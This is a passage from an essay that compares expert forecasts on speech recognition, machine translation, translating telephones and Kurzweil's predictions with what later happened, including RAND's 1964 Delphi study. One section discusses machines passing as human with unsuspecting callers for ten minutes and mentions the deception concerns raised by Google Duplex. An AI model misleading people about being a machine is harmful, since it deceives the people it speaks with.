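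The second reason is that speech researchers didn't foresee how machines would get there. In 2003 most systems used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of short sounds and estimate how likely each is to follow the last. Asked when most systems would stop using these models, 41% of respondents answered "never". Only 19% said machines would never match a transcriber. So if everyone answered both questions, at least 22% expected machines to match people while the old models remained in use. Whisper uses a transformer instead. The 1997 survey didn't include the question about hidden Markov models, but its respondents could hardly have known about transformers, which Google researchers introduced 20 years later.

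The best argument that the 1997 group had skill is that it correctly expected a hard problem to take a long time. The group predicted that dictation on PCs would take three years and transcription at human accuracy would take 23. This shows that they could tell hard problems from easy ones, but not that they could predict when they would be solved to within a few years. Their individual answers on transcription ranged from 1997 to 3001.

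### Translating telephones and human interpreters

The statement about translating telephones requires only that two people far apart can talk without a shared language, and it sets no standard of accuracy. A generous judge would say it came true in December 2014, when Microsoft launched Skype Translator. By 2025 Samsung, Google and Apple all sold phones that could translate calls live, so it is hard to argue that the statement was still false by then.

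The median forecasts of 2030 to 2040 were therefore at least five years too late, and up to 26 years too late if Skype counts as a translating telephone. The 2015 and 2021 medians are especially puzzling because the service already existed. Perhaps respondents thought a translating telephone had to work in most languages or make few errors. At least one person in 2015 dated the milestone to 2012, so specialists disagreed about whether it had already been met.

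It is harder to judge whether machines match human interpreters. Interpreters have to keep up with the speaker, and they leave things out when they fall behind. A machine can beat them on accuracy if it waits for the end of each sentence, but the delay makes conversation awkward. The translation tests described earlier don't settle the question, because they compared machines with translators who had time to revise, and raters scored written text.

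The 2025 WMT results are still informative because machines often outscored professional translators, who have time to revise and so should usually be more accurate than interpreters. However, a live system also has to recognize the speech correctly. If it transcribes 95% of sentences well enough and translates 95% of those correctly, about 90% of all sentences end up correctly translated.

Machines had therefore probably matched interpreters by 2026 on clear speech in a few well-resourced language pairs, if a pause after each sentence is acceptable. That would make the 2021 median forecast of 2036 about ten years too late. For fast, overlapping conversation or a low-resource language, 2036 could still be a good forecast. Huang's 2015 prediction that machines would translate a voice as well as a human by 2020 was too early by either standard.

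### Ten minutes on the telephone

The remaining statement is that a person can talk to a machine on the phone for more than ten minutes "without realising it isn't human". The person need not be looking for signs of a machine, so this is much easier to meet than a test in which judges know that some callers are artificial.

Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that makes phone calls, in May 2018, and Moore notes that it raised concerns about deceiving people. Those calls were short bookings, whereas a ten-minute chat needs a convincing voice, quick replies and the ability to discuss whatever comes up. By 2025 AI voices fooled many listeners, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, announced in 2024, could respond to speech in about a third of a second. Language models could already discuss almost any subject.

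Together these make it likely that a machine could have passed as human with an unsuspecting caller by 2025. The evidence is indirect, because the listening experiments used short recordings instead of conversations, and a caller might recognize a machine because it is too patient or too well informed. If 2025 is right, the 2021 median was five years too late. Specialists also revised their forecasts more sensibly for this statement than for any other. They gave 2050 three times in a row, then 2035 in 2015 and 2030 in 2021.

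### Kurzweil's dates

Six of the statements added in 2003 come from books by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for optimistic forecasts, so the survey respondents' predictions can be compared directly with his.

| Statement | Kurzweil | ASRU median, 2003 | ASRU median, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephones translate between callers | 2000s | 2030 | 2034 |
| Intelligent machines answer the telephone | 2000s | 2015 | 2030 |
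| People create most text by speaking | 2009 | 2100 | 2050 |
| Most routine business is with a virtual person | 2009 | 2043 | 2070 |
| Most computing is by speech and gesture | 2019 | 2053 | 2050 |
| Pocket listening machines for people with hearing loss are common | 2019 | 2020 | 2026 |

Kurzweil was clearly wrong about dictated text, virtual salespeople, and speech and gesture replacing other ways of using a computer, and the specialists were right to expect those changes much later, if at all. Kurzweil came closer on translating telephones. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he concedes that none were on sale in early June 2009 but points to phone apps released later that year, including Jibbigo, which translated speech between Spanish and English. He had predicted that people would commonly use such telephones for many language pairs. Long Now's *Is Kurzweil's Future Arriving*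 notes that he accepts one could quibble about how common the apps were. If Skype Translator is the first good example, Kurzweil's date was about five years too early and the 2003 specialists' date was 16 years too late.

Kurzweil could also be too cautious. Slashdot's *Kurzweil* (2011) reports his forecast of human-level machine translation by 2029, about five years after machines probably matched an untrained bilingual person. The forecast seems more accurate under a stricter standard, such as translating literature as well as a professional.

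Members of the public were also more optimistic than specialists when Moore, Li and Liao (2016) gave them a modified version of the ASRU survey, reported in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*. Optimism makes forecasts about what machines can do more accurate, because the specialists' recent dates for these were mostly too late, but it makes forecasts about people's habits less accurate. Most of the people surveyed still preferred typing to talking.

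### Automatic translators by the 1970s

In an older forecast, experts made the opposite mistake. In 1963 and 1964, the American research organisation RAND used the Delphi method to ask experts about the next 50 years. In this method, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own or explain why they disagree. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes four rounds with six panels. Of about 150 people invited, 82 answered at least one questionnaire.

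Two panels forecast when automatic translation would arrive. The science panel's list, ordered by median date, places "automated language translators" just after new building materials (1971) and before reliable weather forecasts (about 1975). The automation panel placed a translator with correct grammar between items expected in 1974 and 1979. Gordon and Helmer therefore included translating machines in their description of the world in 1984.

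RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) counts automated translators among the predictions that came true, but they arrived much later than predicted. Google's neural system, which came close to bilingual people on simple French and Spanish sentences, appeared in 2016, about 40 years after the panels' dates. Discussion between rounds typically narrowed the range of the middle half of the experts' answers by three-eighths, but on translation they still agreed on a date that was far too early.
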